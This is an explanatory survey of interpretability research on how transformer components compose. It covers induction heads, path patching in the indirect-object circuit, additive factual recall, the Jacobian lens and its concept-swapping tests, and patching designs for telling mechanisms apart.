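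GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. These form 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, each a possible virtual head. Elhage and colleagues measured how much such pairs contributed in their two-layer model by freezing the attention patterns and limiting how many heads a path could pass through. Paths through two heads improved the model's predictions only slightly, but the researchers speculated that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

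A composition score is computed from the weights alone, so a high score means that *h*₂ can read what *h*₁ writes, but not that it does so on a particular prompt. The score is also easy to get wrong. A software bug affected the original composition diagram, and the corrected version showed more composition than the main text describes. Two heads that seemed to depend on a single earlier head also read from another.

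### The induction head, step by step

Key composition makes the induction circuit possible. In the sequence A B C A, a good continuation is B because B followed A the first time. At each position, a previous-token head in the first layer adds the identity of the preceding token to the residual stream, so the position of B then contains both "B" and "follows A".

In the second layer, the induction head at the last position forms a query from its own token, A. The keys come from the part of the stream that the previous-token head wrote. Suppose that a match gives an attention score of 6 and everything else gives 0:

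| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Score for the query from the last A | What the head copies if it reads here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Nothing useful | 0 | A |
| 2 | B | "Follows A" | 6 | B |
| 3 | C | "Follows B" | 0 | C |
| 4 | A | "Follows C" | 0 | A |

After the softmax, position 2 has 99.3% of the weight. The head copies the token there, B, and raises its logit. Without the previous-token head, all four scores would be 0 and each position would get a quarter of the weight, so this head would copy A twice as strongly as B.

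The second layer is necessary here because the key at B must contain information about the token before it, which only an earlier head can have moved there. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

An induction head also passes the test for integration. Suppose it adds 3 to the logit of B when it finds a match and 0 when it doesn't. Replacing either A in A B C A with D breaks the match, but replacing both gives D B C D, which restores it, so the head adds 3 again. The interaction is 3 − 0 − 0 + 3 = 6. A sum of separate contributions from the two words can't produce this, because the head's output depends on whether they are the same.

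The attention map of an induction head shows that it reads B, but not that the earlier head at B put the matching key there. Gradient-based methods, which estimate the effect of very small changes, can also miss this dependence. A small change to the key barely alters the attention weight when the head already puts nearly all its weight on one position.

### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

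To find out which components feed which, a researcher needs to alter one connection at a time. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to isolate the connection from a sending head to a chosen receiver, for instance the queries of another head:

1. Run the model on the base prompt and the donor prompt, and save the output of every head.
2. Run the base prompt again with the sending head's output from the donor run and every other head held at its base output. Record the query that the receiving head would form.
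3. Run the base prompt once more with only that query replaced. Let the later layers compute as usual and measure the logit difference.

They applied the method to GPT-2 small on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average logit difference was 3.56. The donor prompts had the same structure but three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice.

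Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first looking for heads with a direct effect on the logits. Three "name mover" heads stood out. At the end of the sentence, their attention to "Mary" averaged 59%. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers multiplied the vectors at many name tokens by each head's value and output matrices and then by the unembedding. The same name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

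These name mover heads would copy "John" just as readily, so something has to direct them to "Mary". Using path patching on their queries, the researchers found four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for the subject, "John"). When they patched that connection, the name movers shifted attention back to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads signal both the name to avoid and its position, and the position signal has the larger effect.

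The same procedure, applied again to the S-inhibition heads and then to the heads that feed them, produced a chain that contains all three kinds of composition:

| Sending heads | Receiving heads | Kind | What the connection carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Key | That "went" follows "John" |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | S-inhibition heads | Value | That "John" has appeared before, and where |
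| S-inhibition heads | Name movers | Query | Which name and position to avoid |

Only the name movers carry the answer. The other heads carry information about positions and repetitions, which changes where the name movers read. In this circuit the induction heads supply a pointer to the first "John", although such heads usually predict the next word. Patching in an altered position signal at the duplicate-token and induction heads did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in a different name at the same position did less than 8% as much.

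If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the share of prompts on which GPT-2 preferred "John" rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the share was 0.4%.

The full circuit has 26 heads, including backup heads for the name movers. It retained 87% of the logit difference when the researchers replaced all other activations with their averages. But when they searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the whole model differently, they found gaps in logit difference of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original difference, so the circuit leaves out parts that the model can use. It also leaves out the MLPs, although the model failed when the researchers removed all of them after the first layer.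 It could do without almost any single MLP.

### Adding independent contributions

A model can also answer without a long chain of steps by adding up the outputs of several components, none of which has to rank the correct answer first by itself. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) argues that factual recall works mainly this way. It calls a mechanism additive if several components independently raise the logit of the correct answer and favour meaningfully different sets of words that overlap on that answer.

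Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", one group of components might add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", because both are associated with the Colosseum. Another might add 2 to "Italy" and "Spain", because both are countries. The sum is 4 for "Italy" and 2 for each of the others, so "Italy" is about 7.4 times as likely as either. Neither group computes both that the Colosseum is in Italy and that Italy is a country.

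To measure each component's contribution, the researchers multiplied its output by the unembedding, a method called direct logit attribution. They also split each head's output by the tokens it came from. In Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, they found four mechanisms:

- Subject heads read the subject and add its attributes. One such head still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
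- Relation heads read the words of the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads read both and add a contribution from each.
- MLPs at the final position promote the whole category that the relation asks for.

A subject head can deliver "basketball" to the final position even when the question is about a country. No later step has to remove it, as long as the other mechanisms raise the right country's logit higher.

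Addition can also produce an answer that looks like the result of a logical AND. In a toy example from the paper, a network checks whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant adds 1.5 to the logit for "false". For 12, the logit difference is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the answer is "true". The difference is −0.5 for 8 and 9, which each meet one condition, and −1.5 for 7, which meets neither. The two-site test on these differences gives 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0, so the two circuits don't interact. But the answer is "true" only when both conditions hold, so a researcher who recorded only whether the answer changed would find an interaction that comes entirely from the cutoff at zero.

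The evidence for additivity in Pythia is good but covers only the last step. A subject head reads a vector that early MLPs have already enriched, so each term in the sum may itself be the result of several sequential steps. The terms also aren't fully independent, because subject information spreads to the relation's tokens before the mixed heads read them, and the relation sometimes affects how strongly a subject head attends. Patching the main relation heads did not reduce performance on average, which supports the claim that their output doesn't depend on the subject, but preliminary results suggest that this claim is less true of larger models. The data set was small and handwritten, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's ten most likely words.

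Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models tend to add up many shallow circuits because this requires fewer steps of composition. If so, a correct answer to a question that seems to need two steps is weak evidence that the model carried out both steps.

### Applying a function by moving positions

Some tasks are hard to solve by adding up associations, because the rule is new each time. In Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), *Circuit explained*, a small transformer learned to apply made-up functions to new arguments. Each prompt assigns colours to symbols, for example A = red, B = blue and D = pink. It also gives an example of a function S, such as "B S D = pink blue pink". Here S outputs the colour of its second argument, then its first, then its second again. The model must then work out "A S B", which is "blue red blue".

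The transformer has an encoder, which reads the whole prompt, and a decoder, which writes the answer. Each has two layers of eight heads. After training on 10,000 prompts it solved 94% of 2,000 new ones, whose combinations of functions and colour assignments had not occurred in training. Tang and colleagues used path patching and ablation to trace the circuit, which works in three stages:

1. In the worked example, each colour on the right picks up the position of its symbol on the left. The symbol of "pink" is D, in third place, and that of "blue" is B, in first place. The example "pink blue pink" therefore yields the pattern third, first, third.
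2. In the question, A is in first place and B in third. One head sends these positions to the other occurrences of A and B in the prompt, and a second passes them on to the matching colours, so that "red" acquires the label "first" and "blue" the label "third".
3. For each word of the answer, a decoder head reads the next entry in the pattern. The output head uses this entry as its query, finds the colour whose key has the same label, and copies that colour.

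Value composition carries the position labels through the intermediate heads. One of the two chains then provides the output head's query, and the other provides its key. Matching the query to the key integrates the pattern and the question, because the colour that the head copies depends on both.

The researchers tested the explanation by swapping the position labels of A and B in the chain that leads to the output head's keys, while holding its queries fixed. As predicted, the head's attention moved from the correct colour to the other one. Randomly shuffling the labels did not have this effect. Accuracy fell only to 76%, because two other heads do a similar job and rely less on the altered connection. Removing any single head made little difference.

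Linear probes for the function's identity performed no better than chance at any position or layer. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model applies functions without encoding what they mean. The probes could have missed a nonlinear encoding, though, and "meaning" is open to interpretation. S rearranges its arguments, and the model does contain that arrangement, as labels spread across the colours in the example. The results are evidence against a single vector for S that the model could reuse elsewhere.

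The mechanism generalises to new functions but is sensitive to format. Writing "S A B" instead of "A S B" reduced performance to chance, because the circuit relies on the function symbol being second. A high score on new combinations therefore doesn't show which other changes will break the mechanism. A larger version of the model, trained on functions with up to five arguments, developed a similar circuit. The analysis left out the MLPs, and it is not known whether large language models use the same mechanism.

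### Measuring composition without intervening

Path patching needs a suitable donor prompt and many runs. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) proposes UNPACK, which traces composition from a single ordinary run. It fixes all attention weights and neuron activations at their values from that run, then works backwards from the answer's logit, dividing the credit at each step.

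Suppose a head contributes 4 points to the logit of "8", and 3 of them come from what it read at "webs". UNPACK assigns one point each to the head's query, key and value at that position. It then divides each point among the earlier components in proportion to how much they contributed to that query, key or value. Repeating this back to the embeddings gives a set of paths in which every step through a head is labelled as query, key or value.

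On 100 prompts for the indirect-object task, the labels agreed with the circuit from path patching. S-inhibition heads appeared among the inputs to the name movers' queries every time and typically ranked first. They appeared among the inputs to the name movers' keys 48% of the time and typically ranked tenth. UNPACK also recovered the value connection into the S-inhibition heads and the key connection into the induction heads. In a broader test on five Pythia models, the stronger a component's connections were, the more the model's predictions tended to worsen when the researchers cut them, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers.

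These correlations don't make credit a measure of causal effect. First-layer components received high credit whether or not the prompt contained a repeated name. Chen and colleagues compare these components to a constant that the network adds to everything. They could separate them from the task's circuit only with matched prompts that had no repeated name, where heads from the known circuit appeared much less often. This brings back the need for a second prompt. Because the method gives the query, key and value equal credit by design, it can rank the inputs to a head's query but can't show that the query mattered more than the value.

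In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a more abstract measure, from information theory, to try to separate heads that preserve information from heads that combine it. (Other schemes exist, including one with four roles by Aljaafari and Freitas.) They recorded the size of each head's output at every token while a model answered 10 school mathematics questions. For each pair of heads, they estimated how well the two sizes at one token predict the two sizes at the next, and divided this predictive information into parts.

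For a pair of attention heads, the preservation score measures the information that either head alone provides, both at the current token and at the next. The composition score measures the information that only the two heads together provide, again at both tokens. For example, whether two coin tosses match is joint information, because neither toss alone reveals it. Subtracting preservation from composition and averaging over all partners gives each head a single score.

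In Qwen3-8B, high-scoring heads were concentrated in the middle layers and low-scoring heads in the outer ones. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to recognise patterns such as ABBA from sequences like "cat dog dog cat", then tested them on different words, as in "oil pig pig oil". The probes also transferred best in the middle layers. Removing heads from Gemma3-12B reduced accuracy most when the researchers started with the highest-scoring heads, less when they chose heads at random, and least when they started with the lowest-scoring ones.

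The removals show that the score picks out heads that matter for these questions, but not that those heads combine information. The score compares only the sizes of the heads' outputs, and a head that writes "8" can have an output of the same size as one that writes "6". Two heads' output sizes could also be related because both heads respond to a third component, even if neither reads the other's output and no later component uses the two together. High-scoring heads might matter only because they are in the middle layers, which a comparison with low-scoring heads from the same layers could test. To show that two heads' outputs are integrated, a researcher would still have to replace each output separately, then both together, and check whether the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

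## Latent computation: intermediate values that are never written out

Latent computation requires the network to form an intermediate value, *z*, and use it. But a chain of components can reach the right answer without forming an intermediate value like "spider". For example, the small transformer that applied made-up functions moved position labels around, and linear probes found no vector for the function itself.

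Call the answer *f*(*z*, *q*), where *q* is what the question asks about *z*. If *z* is "spider" and *q* is "number of legs", then *f*(*z*, *q*) is 8. To show that a model gets its answer this way, a researcher has to establish four things:

| Condition | In the spider prompt | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The network represents *z* | The activations contain "spider" | The model memorised the question with its answer and never forms "spider" |
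| *z* forms before the answer | "Spider" appears in earlier layers than "8" | "Spider" is a by-product of finding "8" |
| Changing *z* changes the answer | Without "spider", the model stops answering "8" | The model memorised the answer, and "spider" is present but unused |
| The new answer is the one the task assigns to the new *z* | "Ant" in place of "spider" gives 6 | The change caused general damage |

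Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a value that is present but unused to a scoreboard, which tracks a game but can be edited without changing who wins.

Another explanation remains possible even when all four conditions are met. The vector for "ant" may also partly encode "6", because ants have six legs. Replacing "spider" with "ant" would then insert the answer directly, and the model would never have to compute how many legs an ant has. To answer this objection, a researcher has to show that the vector for *z* has an effect that a stored answer could not have.

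A representation of *z* should also work the same way however the model arrived at it. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) tested this on a transformer that runs the same layers several times, using questions that follow a chain of ten facts. The researchers replaced the activation for an intermediate entity with one from a prompt where the model reached the same entity through different facts. The answer stayed the same in more than 98% of cases.

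### The Jacobian lens

To run such tests on the spider prompt, a researcher needs a vector for "spider" in the middle layers. A probe can supply one, but training it requires labelled examples for every concept. Multiplying the activation by the unembedding, as Geva and colleagues did, requires no labels. This method, called the logit lens, assumes that the middle layers encode words the same way as the last layer. That assumption is less accurate for earlier layers.

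Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, to correct for this difference. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Here, each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final residual stream changes when one number in an earlier layer increases slightly. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

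J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

where h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at position *t* after layer ℓ, and h_final(t′) is the final stream at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 text passages of 128 tokens each. To read an activation *h*, they multiply it by this matrix and then let the model's usual last steps turn the result into scores for words:

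lens(h) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ × h))

W_U is the unembedding and "norm" is the final normalisation. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which changes nothing, gives back the logit lens.

The average includes later positions because a model often needs a concept well before it could output the word. It covers many passages because an activation might make "spider" more likely in one sentence for reasons specific to that sentence, and averaging keeps the effects that recur. The top words are therefore the ones that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later, across ordinary text.

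The explainer *J-Space* compares the two lenses on Gemma-3-4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26, and "eight" follows at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first in layers 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it.

A lens that predicts the output well can be bad at revealing intermediate values. The tuned lens, another alternative, learns a correction for each layer so that its output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. On a two-hop question with the intermediate value "Mars" and the answer "red", the tuned lens's top word was "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next word but the best at finding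 known intermediate values, on all six sets of test prompts.

Averaging has a cost, however. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. They show that the lens amplifies a direction *v* of length 1 by

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here *a* is the average size of the effect that a small change along *v* has on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later token positions (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c). If a direction makes "spider" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its ρ_c is 0, and the J-lens misses it even if the model relies on it every time. Finding "spider" with the J-lens is therefore more informative than failing to find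 it.

### Swapping one value for another

The J-lens also gives each word in the vocabulary its own vector in the residual stream, namely that word's row in the matrix W_U J_ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues use these vectors to exchange one concept for another:

1. Take the vectors for the two words, such as "spider" and "ant", and make them the columns of a matrix V.
2. Calculate how much of each vector the activation *h* contains. This gives two coordinates, c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V.
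3. Exchange the two coordinates to get c′.
4. Write the change back into the activation: h_new = h + V(c′ − c).

Suppose the residual stream has only three dimensions, the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (5.6, 0.8, 7) then contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant". Swapping these amounts gives 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", so the activation becomes (4, 4, 7). The third number stays at 7 because both vectors are zero in that dimension. The pseudoinverse is necessary because the two vectors overlap. A plain dot product with the "ant" vector would give 4 instead of 1, because it would include part of the "spider" component.

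The researchers make this swap at every token position and over a range of layers. Unlike activation patching, it needs no donor run and alters only two directions out of thousands. Most of the other information at the same position, such as the language of the text, stays the same.

Such a swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer to the spider prompt from 8 to 6. Other swaps changed a planned word. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model wrote a second line ending in "coming fight", and the J-lens showed "fight" before that line began. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The model wrote "morning" before it reached the rhyme, so the planned word had affected an earlier one.

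In another test, the model read a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and was told that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It then had to choose whether to repeat the last choice or switch, replying with one letter. At the full stop that ended the prompt, the J-lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping the "repeat" and "switch" representations reversed the reply in both versions.

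Gurnee and colleagues measured how often swaps work on 50 two-hop questions with known intermediate values. They replaced each value with a random alternative from the same category and counted a success only if the model's top choice became the answer that fits the new value. Swaps succeeded 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. General damage would rarely produce the one answer that fits a randomly chosen replacement, so these rates are good evidence for the third and fourth conditions. The failures, 30% to 46% of swaps, are harder to interpret because the model may have answered those questions without the intermediate value or represented it in a form that the J-lens vector only partly captured.

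### Intermediate values in order

Arithmetic shows more clearly when each value forms, because the order of the steps is known. Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. On a scale where the last layer is 100, the sum 21 reached the top of the J-lens ranking at around layer 71. The product 42 followed about eight layers later, and the answer 49 only in the final layers.

The researchers confirmed, without using the J-lens, that each value affected the answer at the depth where the J-lens had found it. They averaged the activations over many prompts in which the first sum had some other value, subtracted the average for prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference to the residual stream at a single layer. Around layer 71, this changed the answer to the one implied by the new sum, but it had no effect in earlier or later layers. Replacing 42 in the same way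 worked around layer 79, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. He found the arithmetic results particularly convincing because a second method gave the same depths. But the boundaries may be less sharp than they look because Gurnee and colleagues sampled only 25 layers.

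On the same calculation in Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens showed "doubled" as well as 21 and 42, which suggests that the model had combined "times" and "2" into one operation. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition with representations that the J-lens does not capture.

### Testing for a smuggled answer

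The same calculation directly tests the smuggled-answer objection. Replacing 42 with 63 sharply raised the probability of 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 instead raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. A vector for "63" that carried a fixed answer couldn't raise the probability of 70 in one case and 133 in the other, so later steps must have operated on the 63. This is the best evidence against the objection, although it comes from a single expression.

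For the two-hop questions, Gurnee and colleagues compared the depths at which different swaps took effect. In the spider example, they would swap "spider" for "ant", or "8" for "6" directly, over different ranges of layers. If the "ant" vector worked only because it contained some "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%, at depths where swapping the answer directly did not yet work. Because this is a median, the objection could still hold for individual questions. The comparison also covered only trials in which the swap had succeeded.

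Nanda considers a related alternative explanation in which the model takes no second step. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might work out in parallel that the answer is related to France and that it should be a capital. Adding a "Frenchness" direction to a "capital city" direction could then give "Paris" without the model looking up the capital of France. This is the additive mechanism that Chughtai and colleagues found in factual recall. "France" would still be readable from the activations, and replacing it would still change the answer, because "France" and "Paris" would share the Frenchness direction.

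If the additive explanation is right, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should work about equally well in the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate value worked much better in the layers before the answer formed, so Nanda thinks the additive explanation is unlikely for that model. But this depends on the model and the questions, and Nanda's own replication gave a different result.

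### The part of the vector that matters

J-lens vectors are one way to represent an intermediate value, and the model might use a different one. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built probes for the intermediate values in 90 two-hop prompts. For "China", they averaged the residual stream over prompts with different clues implying China and different questions about it. They then subtracted the average over all the intermediate values.

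They split each probe into two parts. One part lies in what they call the J-space, which contains the activations that a small number of J-lens vectors (usually at most 25) can produce when added together in positive amounts. This part accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. The remainder accounted for the rest. They then repeated the swaps with each part:

| What the researchers swapped | How often the answer followed the swap |
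|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

Changing the remainder affected the answer (third row) mainly because later layers used it to change the J-space part. Preventing this nearly eliminated the effect (last row).

This small part can have most of the effect because an activation can vary widely in a direction that later layers ignore, and only slightly in one they depend on. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the J-lens selects can account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. The comparison somewhat favours the J-space, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on the output. In the commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long make a similar point about the finding that many components read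 from J-lens vectors. They would expect a method of this kind to pick out influential vectors even if each had its influence in a different way.

### One value, several uses

If a model has a single representation of a country, one change to it should alter the answers to many different questions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and made the same swap from "France" to "China" in the model's representation each time. The answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. This test shows whether different later steps can use the same vector. It doesn't concern an unspoken value, because the prompts name the country.

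The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 12 swaps for each question. Of the 192 swaps, 76 produced the appropriate answer, including 42 of the 48 country swaps but none of the 48 number-word swaps. Removing twice as much of the old vector and adding twice as much of the new one raised the total to 101.

When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, and the intended answer often appeared further down the list. Failures were most common when the original concept had only weakly matched its J-lens vector before the swap. This suggests that many swaps changed too little of the model's actual representation.

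The model also doesn't use the same representation for every task. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave it passages in an unnamed language, such as Spanish, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question that followed. The results depended on the task:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
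| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, after the insertion of a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was similar across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all the tasks, so its presence did not indicate whether the model would use it. To continue the text, the model must have relied on other information about the language, perhaps from the Spanish words themselves.

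A test with line lengths gave a slightly different result. In passages with lines of similar length, the swap replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties. The model's answer changed from 46 to 65 when it was asked how many characters were in a line, and from F to S when it was asked for the first letter of that number. But when the model continued the text, it still broke the line in the same place, and no numbers appeared in the J-lens. The model can therefore keep track of a quantity in two ways, and the J-lens detects the one it uses to answer questions.

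The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was already likely to output next. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to almost zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were nearly unaffected. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. This would be expected if written steps can replace values the model would otherwise have to hold internally.

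Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists link to conscious access. They take no position on subjective experience, and the invited commentators differ on how well the comparison holds.

### Nanda's replication

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They calculated its J-lens from 25 passages instead of 1,000. This should make little difference, since Gurnee and colleagues found that even a J-lens calculated from 10 passages beat the other lenses.

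| Test | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Intermediate values in another language | Both reading and changing them worked |
| Misspelled words | Worked |
| Associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others |
| Two-hop facts | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate value |
| Rhyme planning and arithmetic | Failed |

The two-hop result is the opposite of the one in Sonnet 4.5. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may be related in a simple linear way. If so, adding up clues could have been enough to answer them. Nanda suggests that the rhyme and arithmetic experiments may have failed because of experimenter error or a less capable model. The replication supports the claim that Qwen uses unspoken values in some tasks, but doesn't show that it answers two-hop questions in two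 steps.

Nanda still accepts the main conclusion that models store intermediate values in a shared space, and regards the J-lens as a useful approximation to it. But Nanda distinguishes finding variables from finding algorithms. The J-lens finds variables, such as 21 and 42. It doesn't show how the network turned 4 and 17 into 21, except where swapping the variables gives some indication. Path patching finds connections but often doesn't show what they carry.

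There may be exceptions. Some single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary are Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean?" Nanda's team noticed these phrases in the J-lens on ambiguous sentences, often at punctuation. The model normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but when the researchers subtracted the vectors for these phrases, it could respond with nutritional advice instead. Nanda thinks the phrases may represent a decision to work out what an ambiguous sentence means, which would make them variables that stand for a procedure. The evidence is preliminary because the team chose the six test prompts by hand, and removing the vectors entirely, without pushing the activations in the opposite direction, had little effect.

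### Concepts without a single word

The J-lens has one vector for each token, so it has none for a concept that takes several tokens to write. When the intermediate value was "photosynthesis", the best it could show was "phot". Even when each concept is a single token, the lens lists the concepts without showing how they are related. For example, a list containing "spider", "ant" and "larger" would not show which animal the model represents as larger.

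Gurnee and colleagues tried to fill the gap with a "template" for each longer word. They collected passages that stop just before the word would appear, averaged the model's activations at that point, and adjusted the result to make it distinctive. When they swapped the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the model changed its answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" did not have this effect. Like the tuned lens, templates sometimes show the answer too early.

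*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) found templates much less effective in its own tests on five models. With templates, a swap brought the intended answer into the model's ten most likely words and pushed the original out in 1.4% to 9.8% of trials. With the paper's own method of deriving vectors, the rate was 15.7% to 59.4%, depending on the model and the underlying lens. Both rates use a top-ten criterion, which is easier to meet than the top-choice criterion that Gurnee and colleagues used.

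Swapping 42 for 63 worked in the arithmetic prompt, but none of the 48 swaps of number words did. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in a way that doesn't match the vectors for the corresponding words. Model size may also matter. A forum post, *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2, a small, older model, even after the author increased the number of text samples from 30 to 150.

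A swap can also fail because it is made too early or too late in the network. In *MicroLens* (2026), Gemma-3-4B had to give the opposite of a word, such as "due" for "undue". Swapping "undue" for "rural" changed the answer to "urban", but only in layers 18 to 20. At layer 12 the J-lens could not yet identify either word, and by layer 21 information about the original word had already moved to later tokens. For "comfortable", the J-lens first ranked the word among its top five at layer 23, after this transfer, so swapping it for "unfold" never produced "fold". The model must have processed "comfortable" in earlier layers, in a form that the J-lens vector did not match.

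## Experiments that separate the three mechanisms

In the patching example with the spider and the bee, the recovery score couldn't show whether the replaced activation held "honey", "bee" or "6", because all three lead to the same answer. A better experiment uses two prompts chosen so that each possibility leads to a different answer.

Suppose that a model reads a passage and a table, and has to give the number that the table assigns to the passage's language:

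| | Base prompt | Donor prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | In Spanish | In French |
| Table | Spanish = 7, French = 2 | French = 4 |
| Correct answer | 7 | 4 |

The researcher replaces an activation at the final position of the base run with the corresponding activation from the donor run. If the model still answers "7", the patch had no effect on the answer. If it answers "4", the patch transferred the finished answer. If it answers "2", the patch transferred the donor's language, and later layers looked up that language in the base table.

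The key result is "2", which the patch can't have copied because it appears nowhere in the donor prompt. The base run doesn't produce it either. To reach "2", the network has to combine "French" from one prompt with "French = 2" from the other. This is evidence of latent computation, because the language isn't named in either passage, and of integration, because the answer depends on both the language and the table. It doesn't show how the language reached the final position. To test for routing, the researcher has to patch only the output of attention, or block the connections that might have carried the language there.

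### Telling a new answer from damage

A damaged network can also answer "2". Suppose that the base table has three more entries, German = 5, Italian = 9 and Polish = 1, and that the model always answers "7" before the patch. If the patch wrecks the computation and the model then picks evenly among the five numbers, "2" rises from 0% to 20% of answers. The other wrong answers rise by the same amount, so they provide the right comparison:

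excess = share of "2" − average share of the other wrong answers

For evenly spread damage, the excess is 20% − 20% = 0. If "2" makes up 44% of the answers and the other three average 4%, the excess is 40 percentage points, which evenly spread damage can't explain. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) used this measure in an experiment much like the constructed one. One run had instead compared the patched answers with the unpatched ones and produced six false positives.

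In practice, damage may not affect all answers evenly. A model that has lost the information "Spanish" may shift towards a related language, or towards a number it tends to output. Varying the languages and reshuffling the tables between pairs prevents the same answer from benefiting every time. In Mazaheri's experiment, the remaining bias was between −1.5 and +0.4 percentage points, depending on how the bases and donors were matched.

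The order of the rows also matters. If French is in the first row of the donor table, an activation that holds only "first row" makes the base run output "7", which looks like no effect. Moving French to the third row of the donor table solves this, because an activation that holds only "third row" selects German in the base table and makes the base run output "5".

### Position, name or pointer

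Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, built prompts of this kind to find out how models look up an item in a list. In the base prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the donor prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. A patch at the last token can then have four results:

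| What the patch moves | Answer in the base run |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair (second) | Jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | Ale |
| A pointer to the item itself (pie) | Pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tea |

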